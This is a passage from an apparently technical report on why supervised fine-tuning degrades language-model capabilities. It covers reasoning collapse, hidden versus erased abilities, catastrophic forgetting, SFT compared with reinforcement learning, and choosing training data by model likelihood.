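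Versions that were less probable under the student model did more harm here, unlike in the May experiments. Matching the content may have made that relationship easier to see, but with only four writers it could be a coincidence. The relationship also didn't hold clearly on other tests. The versions didn't clearly differ on 400 MMLU questions, which fits the earlier pattern, but they all lowered scores on 400 MATH problems by about the same amount, which does not fit it.

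In a separate experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 9,963 answers from Claude Opus, including its reasoning. With LoRA, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from about 70% to 48%. When they trained all the weights, it fell to 50.5%, and the model gave a final answer to only about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% before. A higher length limit wouldn't have helped much, because the answers it did give came early. It scored below the starting model even on the questions it finished, so its reasoning had become worse too.

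### Models that stop reasoning

The finding that reasoning models keep their ability when SFT covers only their final answers needs a qualification. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on chemistry answers that contained explanations but no separate chain of thought. They then counted how often each model still wrote a complete, non-empty chain of thought.

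After training, Qwen3-8B could still reason well but had partly stopped doing so. On GSM8K, it reasoned on only 60% of the problems, and its overall accuracy was 80%. It was right 98% of the time when it reasoned, so its other answers were right only about 53% of the time.

How much reasoning the models lost depended on whether the training software represented a missing chain of thought as an empty block or left the block out. OLMo-3-7B still reasoned on 80% of GSM8K problems after training with empty blocks, but on only 45% without them. For a Llama 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the figures were 100% and 58%. Qwen3-8B kept more of its reasoning without the blocks. It also kept most of its reasoning when the empty block was present but didn't count toward the training loss. A similar difference may explain why the Qwen models in the May experiments lost nothing.

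Accuracy among answers with valid reasoning can also be misleading, because the model may be reasoning mainly on the easier questions. Comparing it with the starting model's accuracy on exactly those questions, as de la Fuente and Conmy did, addresses this problem.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes the same failure in a practical project. Its developers took two Qwen3 models they had already adapted to Cantonese and fine-tuned them on about 75,000 demonstrations to improve translation and reasoning in that language. The table shows the average benchmark score and the mean chain-of-thought length on eight trial prompts.

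| Stage | 8B score | 8B reasoning tokens | 30B score | 30B reasoning tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before SFT | 69.5 | 468 | 74.4 | 1,442 |
| After SFT | 49.0 | 26 | 61.9 | 158 |
| After preference tuning | 59.2 | 332 | 64.2 | 322 |

The developers removed the reasoning from a quarter of the 8B model's demonstrations so that the model could still answer without reasoning. After fine-tuning, it left the reasoning block empty in 64.5% of its answers to a large set of prompts. The 30B model learned short reasoning from the Cantonese demonstrations, but on the benchmark it hit the 16,384-token limit in a quarter of its answers, often because it found the right result and then kept rechecking it. It lost 23 points on MMLU but very little on questions about Hong Kong culture and language, which doesn't fit a general loss of knowledge.

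Preference tuning on the models' own answers recovered half of the 8B model's loss. Both models recovered substantially after a further stage of reinforcement learning, even though the 30B model's reasoning on the trial prompts was then as short as after SFT, at 155 tokens. Short reasoning therefore doesn't prove damage, but it is a reason to look further.

### Erased or hidden ability

The strongest evidence that the model still has the lost ability is how little training it takes to recover it. In the May experiments, students that had trained on Llama's answers received a little more SFT, this time on chat answers they had written themselves before the damage. This usually restored most of the original performance quickly, even though the prompts were unrelated to the benchmarks. A model can't learn Olympiad mathematics from a small set of chat answers, so most of the ability must still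 have been there.

The effect of these restoring answers depends on which model writes them. De la Fuente and Conmy supplemented the Claude Opus data used to fine-tune Qwen3-32B with 2,956 answers to generic prompts. The fine-tuned model scored 71.7% on GPQA-Diamond when Qwen3-32B had written the added answers, but 38.9% when Sonnet had answered the same prompts, which is lower than with no added data. Each version was trained only once, but the difference is too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

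Repeated sampling gives a less complete recovery. The May researchers compared Qwen3-30B before and after training on Llama's answers, with up to 64 attempts at each Olympiad problem. The gap in pass@k narrowed with more attempts but never closed. The model may have lost some ability, or 64 attempts may be too few to find it. If a model's chance of solving a problem falls from 5% to 0.5% per attempt, its pass@64 on that problem falls from 96% to 27%, even though the model can still solve it.

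The researchers trained the model on Olympiad problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. This often restored ability, but not consistently. They suspect that better settings would have recovered more.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, report much more reliable recovery. They fine-tuned the base model OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K solutions, with deliberate errors in up to 100% of them, and then ran GRPO on correct problems. Scores are pass@2:

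| Training before GRPO | After SFT | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 35.0 |
| Correct solutions | 43.6 | 60.7 |
| All solutions corrupted, average | 13.8 | about 60 |
| Eight short examples with wrong sums | – | 69.3 |

The worst of the 360 corrupted versions scored almost zero after SFT, yet none ended more than 1.83 points below the version trained on correct solutions. The eight short examples showed only the layout of a solution and nothing useful about arithmetic, but they worked better than thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning taught the reasoning.

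This kind of recovery differs from the one in the May experiments. OLMo-2-1B scored 22% on a single attempt at the start and far higher after 40,000 steps of GRPO on the same kind of problem as the test. The result shows that the model could still learn to solve these problems after bad SFT. It doesn't show that an earlier ability came back, or how the model would do on skills outside GSM8K.

Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation between scores before and after GRPO, even with 32 attempts per problem, whereas Kang and colleagues found that pass@k with a large k predicts the result of reinforcement learning well. These findings are compatible because the final scores in the GSM8K experiment differed by little more than sampling error, so there was little variation to predict.

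Most of the evidence for hidden ability comes from training with LoRA, which might cause only shallow changes because it leaves the original weights in place. The May researchers therefore repeated the experiment on the students below 100 billion parameters, this time training all the weights. The Qwen students again recovered fully after SFT on their own earlier answers. Llama-70B recovered less, and its loss appeared in both mode A and mode B. It may have had trouble telling its own answers from those of its smaller relative, but the researchers don't know why that would matter only when all the weights change. Some of Llama-70B's loss may have been real damage.

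### Implicit inference and spurious forgetting

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan had already proposed in 2024 that fine-tuning hides abilities, and they explained forgetting through implicit inference. On this view, a language model in effect infers its task from the prompt and then applies the skill for that task. Fine-tuning makes it more likely to infer the task it was fine-tuned on, even when the prompt calls for another. The skill for the other task may be intact, and a different prompt can bring it back. Prefilling an answer in the model's old style works in much the same way.

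In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance without a loss of knowledge. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

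To test whether the model had retained the old facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, which covered different facts. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they did this right after the collapse, and to 96% when they did it at the end of the new training. The retraining couldn't have supplied the tested facts, so the model must have retained them. They also found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores on some tasks in a series fell to zero, then recovered as it trained on later tasks.

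Two later studies suggest that hiding and erasing are separate processes. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) also used invented biographies, but arranged the data so that no new answer was an answer to the old questions they tracked. Recall of the old facts collapsed, partly returned as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined.

Their explanation starts from a simple model of memory. Let h be the model's internal representation of an old fact, α the amount of structure that all facts share, and δ the average error gradient over the new facts. Early in training, h changes at the rate

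dh/dt = −α δ

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all of them move together. Suppose the right answer to an old question has a score of 6, another old answer 3 and a new answer 1, and the model picks the answer with the highest score. If the shift adds 7 to every new answer, the model picks the new answer, which now scores 8. The old answers are still in the right order, so removing the shift makes the model pick the right one again. The lasting loss comes from slower changes that differ from fact to fact and disturb that order.

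Palit and colleagues tested this on the pretrained model OLMo 2 1B. When they removed the largest direction of change from each weight matrix, most of the hidden facts came back. Removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. Further training restored the old facts when the new ones were arbitrary, such as invented people with random employers, but not when the new ones followed a pattern, as products and their manufacturers do. Waiting for a fine-tuned model to recover by itself is therefore unreliable.

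In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned it on text that used only half of the expansions. The model soon stopped writing the other half. But when those expansions appeared in its input, it still interpreted them correctly and predicted what came next almost as well as possible. It lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps.

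The model stopped using the dropped expansions after a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and stopped understanding them after a time proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. These models were small and the skills simple, so the numbers won't carry over to an 8-billion-parameter model. But the pattern fits the May experiments, and it suggests that a short fine-tuning run is more likely to have hidden an ability than erased it.

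### Comparing styles, prefilling answers and measuring pass@k

The check needs about 200 problems that require long answers and have results a program can verify. Both the starting model and the fine-tuned model should answer all of them. If the check used only the problems that the fine-tuned model alone got wrong, that model would get some of these right on a second attempt anyway, which would look like recovery.

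The first comparison is of the answers' form. For each model, useful figures include:

- the median length of the answer and of the chain of thought
- the share of answers with an empty or missing chain of thought
- the share that never reach a final result
- the share that use mathematical typesetting, headings or numbered steps
- the share in which the model checks its own work

Comparing these figures with the same figures for the training demonstrations shows whether the model's style has moved toward its teacher's. A shift doesn't prove that style caused the loss, since models can still do mathematics when writing in an unusual style, such as pirate speech. But if the style hasn't changed at all, it is much less likely to explain the loss.

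Prefilling tests the cause more directly. The developer cuts off the starting model's answers after, say, 50, 100 and 200 tokens and has the fine-tuned model finish them. These openings give away part of the solution, so the developer should compare them with openings from correct answers in the teacher's style, cut at a similar point in the working. If the starting model's openings help much more than the teacher-style ones, the fine-tuned model can probably still solve the problems but no longer starts its answers in a way that suits it.

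Pass@k then helps show whether the model can still solve a problem when given several attempts. In this example, the starting model solves each problem in half of its attempts. Two fine-tuned models both have a pass@1 of 25%. One solves each problem in a quarter of its attempts, while the other still solves half of the problems as often as before and never solves the rest.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
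| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 50% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Less reliable on every problem | 25% | 68% | 99% | 100% |
| Unable to solve half the problems | 25% | 47% | 50% | 50% |

Real results will usually lie between the two. Multiple-choice questions are unsuitable for this test because random guessing will almost always hit the right option within 64 attempts.

When the results are unclear, the most informative test is a short run of SFT on the starting model's own answers to unrelated chat prompts. If the score recovers, the ability was hidden. If it stays low, the run may have been too short or the learning rate too small, but after full-weight training a low score is also some evidence of real damage.

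## Checking for forgetting of skills the training data leave out

A model can lose a skill even when every demonstration is correct, because none of them uses that skill. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem in small neural networks in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. Most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. It happens because many skills depend on the same weights, and SFT adjusts those weights to fit only the training examples.

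### How training on one skill changes another

Take a toy model with two weights, both equal to 1. It multiplies each weight by one number in the input and adds the results. An old skill requires the output 2 for the input (1, 1), which the model gets right. A new demonstration requires the output 3 for the input (1, 0), for which the model gives 1. Training on the new demonstration alone goes like this:

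1. Only the first weight affects the new output, because the second input number is zero.
2. Training raises the first weight from 1 to 3 and leaves the second at 1. The new output is now right.
3. The old input also uses the first weight, so its output rises from 2 to 4, which is wrong.

Weights of 3 and −1 would have given both correct outputs. Training didn't reach them because the loss did not include the old example. If the new demonstration had required 1.2 instead of 3, the old output would have moved only to 2.2.

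In a real model, a small training step of size η on new data changes the loss on an old skill by about

ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

where each g is a gradient, the list of how strongly a loss responds to each weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the old skill improves, which is how training on mathematics can help with physics. If they conflict, the old skill gets worse. SFT computes only g_new, so it can't tell which is happening.

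Fine-tuning can weaken a skill that the new data leave out, even if nothing in the data contradicts it. In the grammar experiment by Luo and colleagues, the model stopped writing expansions that the fine-tuning text omitted. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trace much of forgetting to a similar effect on single tokens. At every position, training raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all others, so the score of a token that never occurs in the data is only lowered. For a given starting model, they could rank datasets by risk before training by counting the tokens in each.

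### Why the distance from the model's own answers matters

The quality of the answers affects how far the weights have to move. When the model assigns the next token in a demonstration a probability P, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − P. The push is therefore 4.5 times as large for a token assigned a probability of 10% as for one assigned 80% (0.9 versus 0.2).

If the model instead trains on fresh samples of its own answers, with none filtered out, the pushes cancel on average:

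Σ P(y) ∇ln P(y) = ∇ Σ P(y) = ∇1 = 0

Training on wrong answers, a weaker teacher's answers or an expert's unfamiliar proofs can require large changes to the model's weights, because all three can be far from what the model would write. The damage from a large change depends on which skills share the affected weights. That may be why training on lists of three-digit numbers in the May experiments harmed the models' mathematics less than training on chat answers did, even though the models predicted the lists less well.

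### What SFT and reinforcement learning minimize

The KL divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln[P(y) / Q(y)]

The average uses P's probabilities, so swapping P and Q changes the result. Let T be the teacher and P the model in training. As described earlier, the average SFT loss splits into the teacher's own randomness and the KL divergence from teacher to model:

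−Σ T(y) ln P(y) = −Σ T(y) ln T(y) + KL(T‖P)

Training can change only the divergence, so SFT minimizes KL(T‖P), the forward KL, which is large when the model gives a low probability to something the teacher writes.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward r(y), here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual objective also penalizes distance from the starting model P₀:

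J = Σ P(y) r(y) − β KL(P‖P₀)

Now define a target distribution P*(y) = P₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β[ln P*(y) − ln P₀(y) + ln Z]. Substituting this into J cancels the P₀ terms and leaves

J = −β KL(P‖P*) + β ln Z

Z is fixed, so raising J means lowering the reverse KL, KL(P‖P*). The reverse KL is large when the model writes answers that are rare under the target.

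Both the targets and the directions differ. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The teacher always writes B, and β is close to zero.

| Answer | Starting model | After ideal SFT | After ideal reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (correct) | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| B (correct) | 5% | 100% | 20% |
| C (wrong) | 75% | 0% | 0% |

Both trained models always answer correctly. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept the starting model's four-to-one preference for A over B, and its KL divergence from the starting model is ln 4, or about 1.4. The SFT model's KL divergence from the starting model is ln 20, or about 3.0.

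### The same tasks learned in three ways

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured how much this matters in practice. They started from four instruct models: Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion. They trained each on one target task at a time, which was following checkable instructions, answering MMLU questions or solving Countdown puzzles. The three training methods were:

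- SFT on answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct
- self-SFT, on up to five answers per prompt that the starting model had written before training
- GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier

Both kinds of SFT used only answers that had passed a correctness check, so wrong answers in the training data can't explain the results. The table shows the gain on the target task and the average loss on the others, which also included MATH and two safety tests. A negative loss is a small improvement. REINFORCE is an older and simpler reinforcement learning method.

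| Starting model and target | SFT: gain / loss | REINFORCE: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
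| Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT gained the most on instruction following, but in most cases it lost more elsewhere than it gained. A smaller learning rate reduced forgetting in self-SFT but also kept the target score lower, even after ten passes over the data instead of two.

Some of the abilities that seem lost may only be hidden. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama 8B model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary chat, fell from 41.6% to zero. A model that loses every comparison has probably stopped writing normal chat answers. A short retraining might bring them back, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

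They tested which part of reinforcement learning protects the other skills. Removing the penalty on distance from the starting model made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE also forgot little, even though REINFORCE, unlike GRPO, does not score each answer against the others in its group. The remaining explanation is that the on-policy data protects the other skills.

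Self-SFT is harder for the theory to explain. The starting model's correct answers are samples from the same target that reinforcement learning aims for, yet self-SFT still caused heavy forgetting. After training on MMLU, both small models lost more from self-SFT than from SFT on the 70B model's answers. A likely reason is that a few fixed answers per prompt represent the target poorly, and a model trained repeatedly on them learns those particular answers.

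A result from Chen and colleagues fits that explanation. At the start of each pass over the prompts, they had the current model write new answers, kept the correct ones and ran SFT on them. This reached target scores similar to or higher than those of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting, so the model doesn't have to write new answers at every step. The evidence covers the two Qwen models on instruction following and MMLU, but not Countdown or the Llama models, which had some of the largest losses.

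### Two bell curves

Chen and colleagues explain the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning with a simulation in which each answer is a single number. In the ideal model, the old behavior is a bell curve centered on −3 with 75% of the probability, and the new behavior is a narrower curve centered on 3.5 with the other 25%. They measure forgetting as the drop in overlap with the old curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the overlap with the new curve has risen by 0.9.

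In the first version, the model in training is a single bell curve that starts near the old behavior and can reach the new behavior only by moving away from the old one. SFT stretches the curve to cover the new data, so it loses slightly less of the old behavior than reinforcement learning does (0.64 compared with 0.70).

In the second version, the model starts with two curves, one near the old behavior and a smaller one centered on 0.5. Reinforcement learning moves the smaller curve to 3.5 and leaves the other almost unchanged, while SFT loses 0.12 of the old overlap. All of the SFT samples lie near 3.5, where the smaller curve gives them much higher probability than the old one, so each SFT step moves probability from the old curve to the smaller one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves for a similar model that the optimum for SFT on new data alone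 gives the old curve zero weight.

A language model has many behaviors before fine-tuning, so the two-curve version is more realistic. But the simulation compares the two methods unevenly. Its SFT samples come only from the new curve, while the target for reinforcement learning contains both curves. If that target were the new curve alone, reinforcement learning would eventually lose the old curve too, because a KL divergence in either direction is zero only when the two distributions match. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) makes the same point about related theory, that the comparison depends on the targets as well as the objectives. SFT also used a learning rate 15 times higher, since it failed to learn the new behavior at the lower rate.

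The simulation has no prompts either, so the two behaviors compete for the same probability. In a language model, an answer to a chess question doesn't compete with an answer to a coding question, but they affect each other through shared weights, which the simulation leaves out. The simulation also shows a limit of reinforcement learning, which began to cause forgetting too when the smaller curve started 4 to 6 units from the new behavior instead of 3.

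### Predicting forgetting from KL divergence

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a single measurement that predicts forgetting under any training method. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using SFT or reinforcement learning with dozens of settings for each, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. The SFT data were correct answers from stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics. Reinforcement learning left scores on the unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics. Repeating the chemistry SFT with 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed the same trade-off between gains in chemistry and losses on the other benchmarks.

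The best predictor of forgetting was KL(P₀‖P), the divergence from the starting model to the fine-tuned one, averaged over prompts from the new task. (Shenfeld and colleagues call this a forward KL too, but it doesn't involve the teacher.) This divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and a developer can measure it without any data on old skills.

They examined the relationship more closely in a small network that had learned to recognize both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even digit as a correct label for an image of an even number. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting about clothing each measure explained.

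| Measure of change | Share explained |
| --- | --- |
| KL(P₀‖P) on the digits | 96% |
| KL(P‖P₀) on the digits | 93% |
| Change in weights, three measures | 34% to 58% |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 52% to 55% |

In this network, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels were closest to the starting model's predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that the choice of training answers matters more than the training method, at least where someone can find the closest correct answers.

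Learning from wrong answers didn't protect old skills. On the chemistry task, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, a form of preference tuning that used other models' right and wrong answers, caused about as much as SFT. The milder effects of preference tuning in Geng and colleagues' experiments may therefore not carry over to every method and dataset.

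Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, among models that are always correct, reinforcement learning finds the one with the smallest KL(P‖P₀). The proof requires the family of models to have a simple geometry that neural networks generally lack, so for neural networks it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result. The researchers don't explain why a large divergence on the new task damages old skills.

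### Where the prediction fails

Chen and colleagues measured the same divergence in their two small models, using 100 examples per task. Each cell shows the average loss on other tasks, with the divergence in brackets.

| Starting model and target | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, instructions | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
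| Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, instructions | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

GRPO always had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the model with the larger divergence forgot less in four of the six comparisons. Divergences also can't be compared across tasks. A divergence of 3.0 came with a 14-point loss after MMLU training, while a divergence of 70.6 came with no loss after Countdown training. Over all the runs, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52.

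Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions using either reinforcement learning or SFT. They identified the attention heads that the model's answers depended on. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text. After reinforcement learning, the model still used 68% of the original heads, compared with 52% after SFT. The reinforcement learning model also kept more of its earlier skills, even though its output had diverged further from the starting model's.

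This is weaker evidence against *RL's Razor* than it appears. The prediction is about divergence on the new task, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks. Their reinforcement learning run also started from the SFT model, so the model that diverged more had also had more training. The head counts also need a baseline. The search selected 297 of the model's 576 heads before training, 265 after SFT and about 296 after reinforcement learning. Random selections of those last two sizes would include 46% and 51% of the original heads, so the overlap after SFT is barely above chance. Running the search twice on the unchanged model would show how much of the difference is noise.

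### Reinforcement learning can forget too

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found more forgetting from reinforcement learning than either earlier comparison did. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base and the instruct model Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell.

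They also ran SFT on 40,000 correct mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B. Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics, while the Qwen model improved on some tests of knowledge and planning but got worse on most others. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the teacher, whose way of solving problems was closer to the Qwen model's. That is plausible, but the Qwen model was a base model, while Gemma was an instruct model and had more trained behavior to lose. Repeating the SFT with Qwen3-14B's instruct version would help separate the two explanations.

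Their theory treats an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. SFT makes the demonstrated strategy more likely, while reinforcement learning favors every strategy that worked on the training problems. Either can harm performance on a task that needs a different strategy. In a sample of 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before reinforcement learning and 2.66 after.

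### Facts the model doesn't know

Training can also weaken a model's recall of facts that the data leave out. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by how reliably the base model PaLM 2-S answered them, then fine-tuned it on different groups. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When they trained it only on unknown facts and stopped early, it still answered 95.6% of the best-known test questions correctly. After 50 passes, when it had memorized the training set, it answered only 55.8% correctly. After equally long training on facts it partly knew, it answered 97.5% correctly.

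Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found that training on more examples can lower a model's scores even in a single pass through the data. They sorted facts about places into five groups by how often a base model could complete them, then trained on 60 or more examples from one group at a time. Scores generally peaked at 240 examples. With facts that Llama-3-8B never completed correctly, training on 1,920 examples gave an average score 8.86 points lower than training on 240. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 14%, comes from a less direct comparison between training on 1,920 unknown facts and on 240 moderately known ones.

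The choice of facts mattered as much as their number. These are Llama-3-8B's scores after training on 1,920 examples:

| Facts in the training data | Recall of the best-known facts | Average over all five groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never completed correctly | 83.5 | 45.5 |
| Moderately known | 90.7 | 57.5 |
| Best known | 93.2 | 53.9 |

These figures compare fine-tuned models with one another, so they don't show degradation as this report defines it. A fact counted as best known if the base model completed it correctly more than 75% of the time, so even 83.5% isn't necessarily below the base model's score.

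In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, and tracked its accuracy on other well-known facts during training. Accuracy first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. There was no such fall when the training data contained only known facts.

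To find out why, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The rest had realistic names with one or two parts replaced by pieces of an identifier. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts.

| Name of the invented place | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Loss on known facts, in points |
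| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million new facts, realistic names caused a loss of 39 points and random identifiers at most 4. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a lack of storage space can't be the reason. Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of memory, in which learning a new fact changes the score of an old one by

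η × (effect on that answer) × (k_new · k_old)

Here k_new and k_old are the model's internal representations of the two subjects. If they are similar, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to say that Milan is in Greece. This is the gradient conflict described at the start of this section, applied to single facts.

Accuracy fell less after fine-tuning on ordinary open data. After SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples, the same model gave better chat answers, but its accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. That accuracy had been higher partway through training.

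### Plotting losses against distance from the training data

The check is to plot how much of each skill the model lost against how far that skill is from the training data. It works best with at least ten skills, all tested under the fair conditions described earlier.

To measure distance, the developer can use an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. For each test question, the distance is one minus the cosine similarity to the closest training prompt, and a skill's distance is the median over its questions. To compare the losses fairly, each should be a share of what the model could have lost:

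(score before − score after) / (score before − score from guessing)

Here is an invented example for a model fine-tuned on mathematics:

| Skill | Distance | Before | After | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics | 0.15 | 60 | 66 | −10% |
| Physics, four options | 0.35 | 55 | 52 | 10% |
| Writing code | 0.60 | 70 | 56 | 20% |
| Following instructions | 0.70 | 75 | 54 | 28% |

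Losses that grow with distance, as they do here, suggest that the model forgot skills missing from the training data. Ren and colleagues' NuminaMath results roughly followed this pattern. If the target skill fell the most, wrong answers in the training data or a weak teacher are more likely causes. A similar loss at every distance points to something that affects all the model's answers, such as a faulty chat template or a habit of writing too briefly.

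Facts should be plotted separately from skills, because the model may forget the facts closest to the training data most. After training on new facts about towns, for example, the developer should test facts the model already knew about towns separately from those it knew about authors. On the skills plot, if all the distant skills need long answers, an unfamiliar reasoning style could produce the same slope as forgetting, so it helps to mark short-answer and long-answer tests differently.

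The divergence used in *RL's Razor* is a useful second measurement for choosing between training runs on the same data. To compute it, the developer has the starting model answer a few hundred of the training prompts and averages ln P₀(y|x) − ln P(y|x) over those answers. Given Chen and colleagues' results, it is better at flagging a run that has moved unusually far from the starting model than at ranking runs with similar divergences.

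A plot with ten or twenty points can show a slope by chance, and skills differ in more than their distance from the training data. A stronger test is a second training run with the same demonstrations and settings, plus a few percent of examples of one lost skill. If that skill recovers and scores on the other distant skills stay low, the skill was probably lost because the data left it out.

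## Choosing, rewriting and weighting the training data

Wrong answers, a weak teacher, an unfamiliar style and missing skills are all problems with the training data, so a developer can often prevent a loss of capability by changing the data and training again from the starting model. The easiest change is to drop some of the answers. Giving some tokens less weight in the training loss takes almost no extra computing but requires changing the training code. Rewriting the demonstrations requires generating new text for each one. Mixing in examples of old skills can take the most computing, because it may make the training set several times as large.

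### Verifying answers and keeping the likeliest ones

Verification comes first, because a model that tends to make a certain mistake will assign high probability to demonstrations that contain it. The check should cover the steps, especially the early ones, as well as the final result. When Misra and colleagues corrupted GSM8K solutions, an error in the first equation lowered scores more than an error in the last one.

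If a question still has several correct answers, the next step is to keep the one that the starting model finds most likely. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, call this method GRAPE. It has three steps:

1. Collect several answers to each question, from existing datasets or from different models.
2. Run the starting model over each answer and record the probability it gives to the text.
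3. Keep the most probable answer to each question and run ordinary SFT on the result.

The paper's formula favors short answers because it uses the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks with every token. An answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each has a log probability of −35.7, while one of 200 tokens at 0.8 each has −44.6. Yet the longer answer is more familiar to the model, with a perplexity of 1.25 compared with 1.43. Ranking by perplexity avoids this bias.

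Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on about 80,800 questions in coding, mathematics and logic. Six models wrote extra answers, and the researchers removed those with wrong results. The table shows the average of nine scores after SFT. All four starting models were base models.

| Starting model | Original answers | Llama-3.1-405B's answers | Three times as many answers | Likeliest answers |
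| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

For every model, the most likely answers worked better than the strongest teacher's answers. Their lead over the original answers is probably overstated for Qwen, because two of its nine scores with the original answers are identical to Llama-3.2-3B's, which looks like a copying error. Without those two tests, the lead shrinks from 11.6 points to 7.4.

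A second experiment isolates the effect of likelihood better. From the data behind Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, Zhang and colleagues took 350,400 prompts with at least two answers each. They trained on the least likely answer to every prompt, a random one, or the likeliest. (The paper labels the first of these "Highest", presumably meaning the highest perplexity.)

| Starting model | Least likely | Random | Likeliest |
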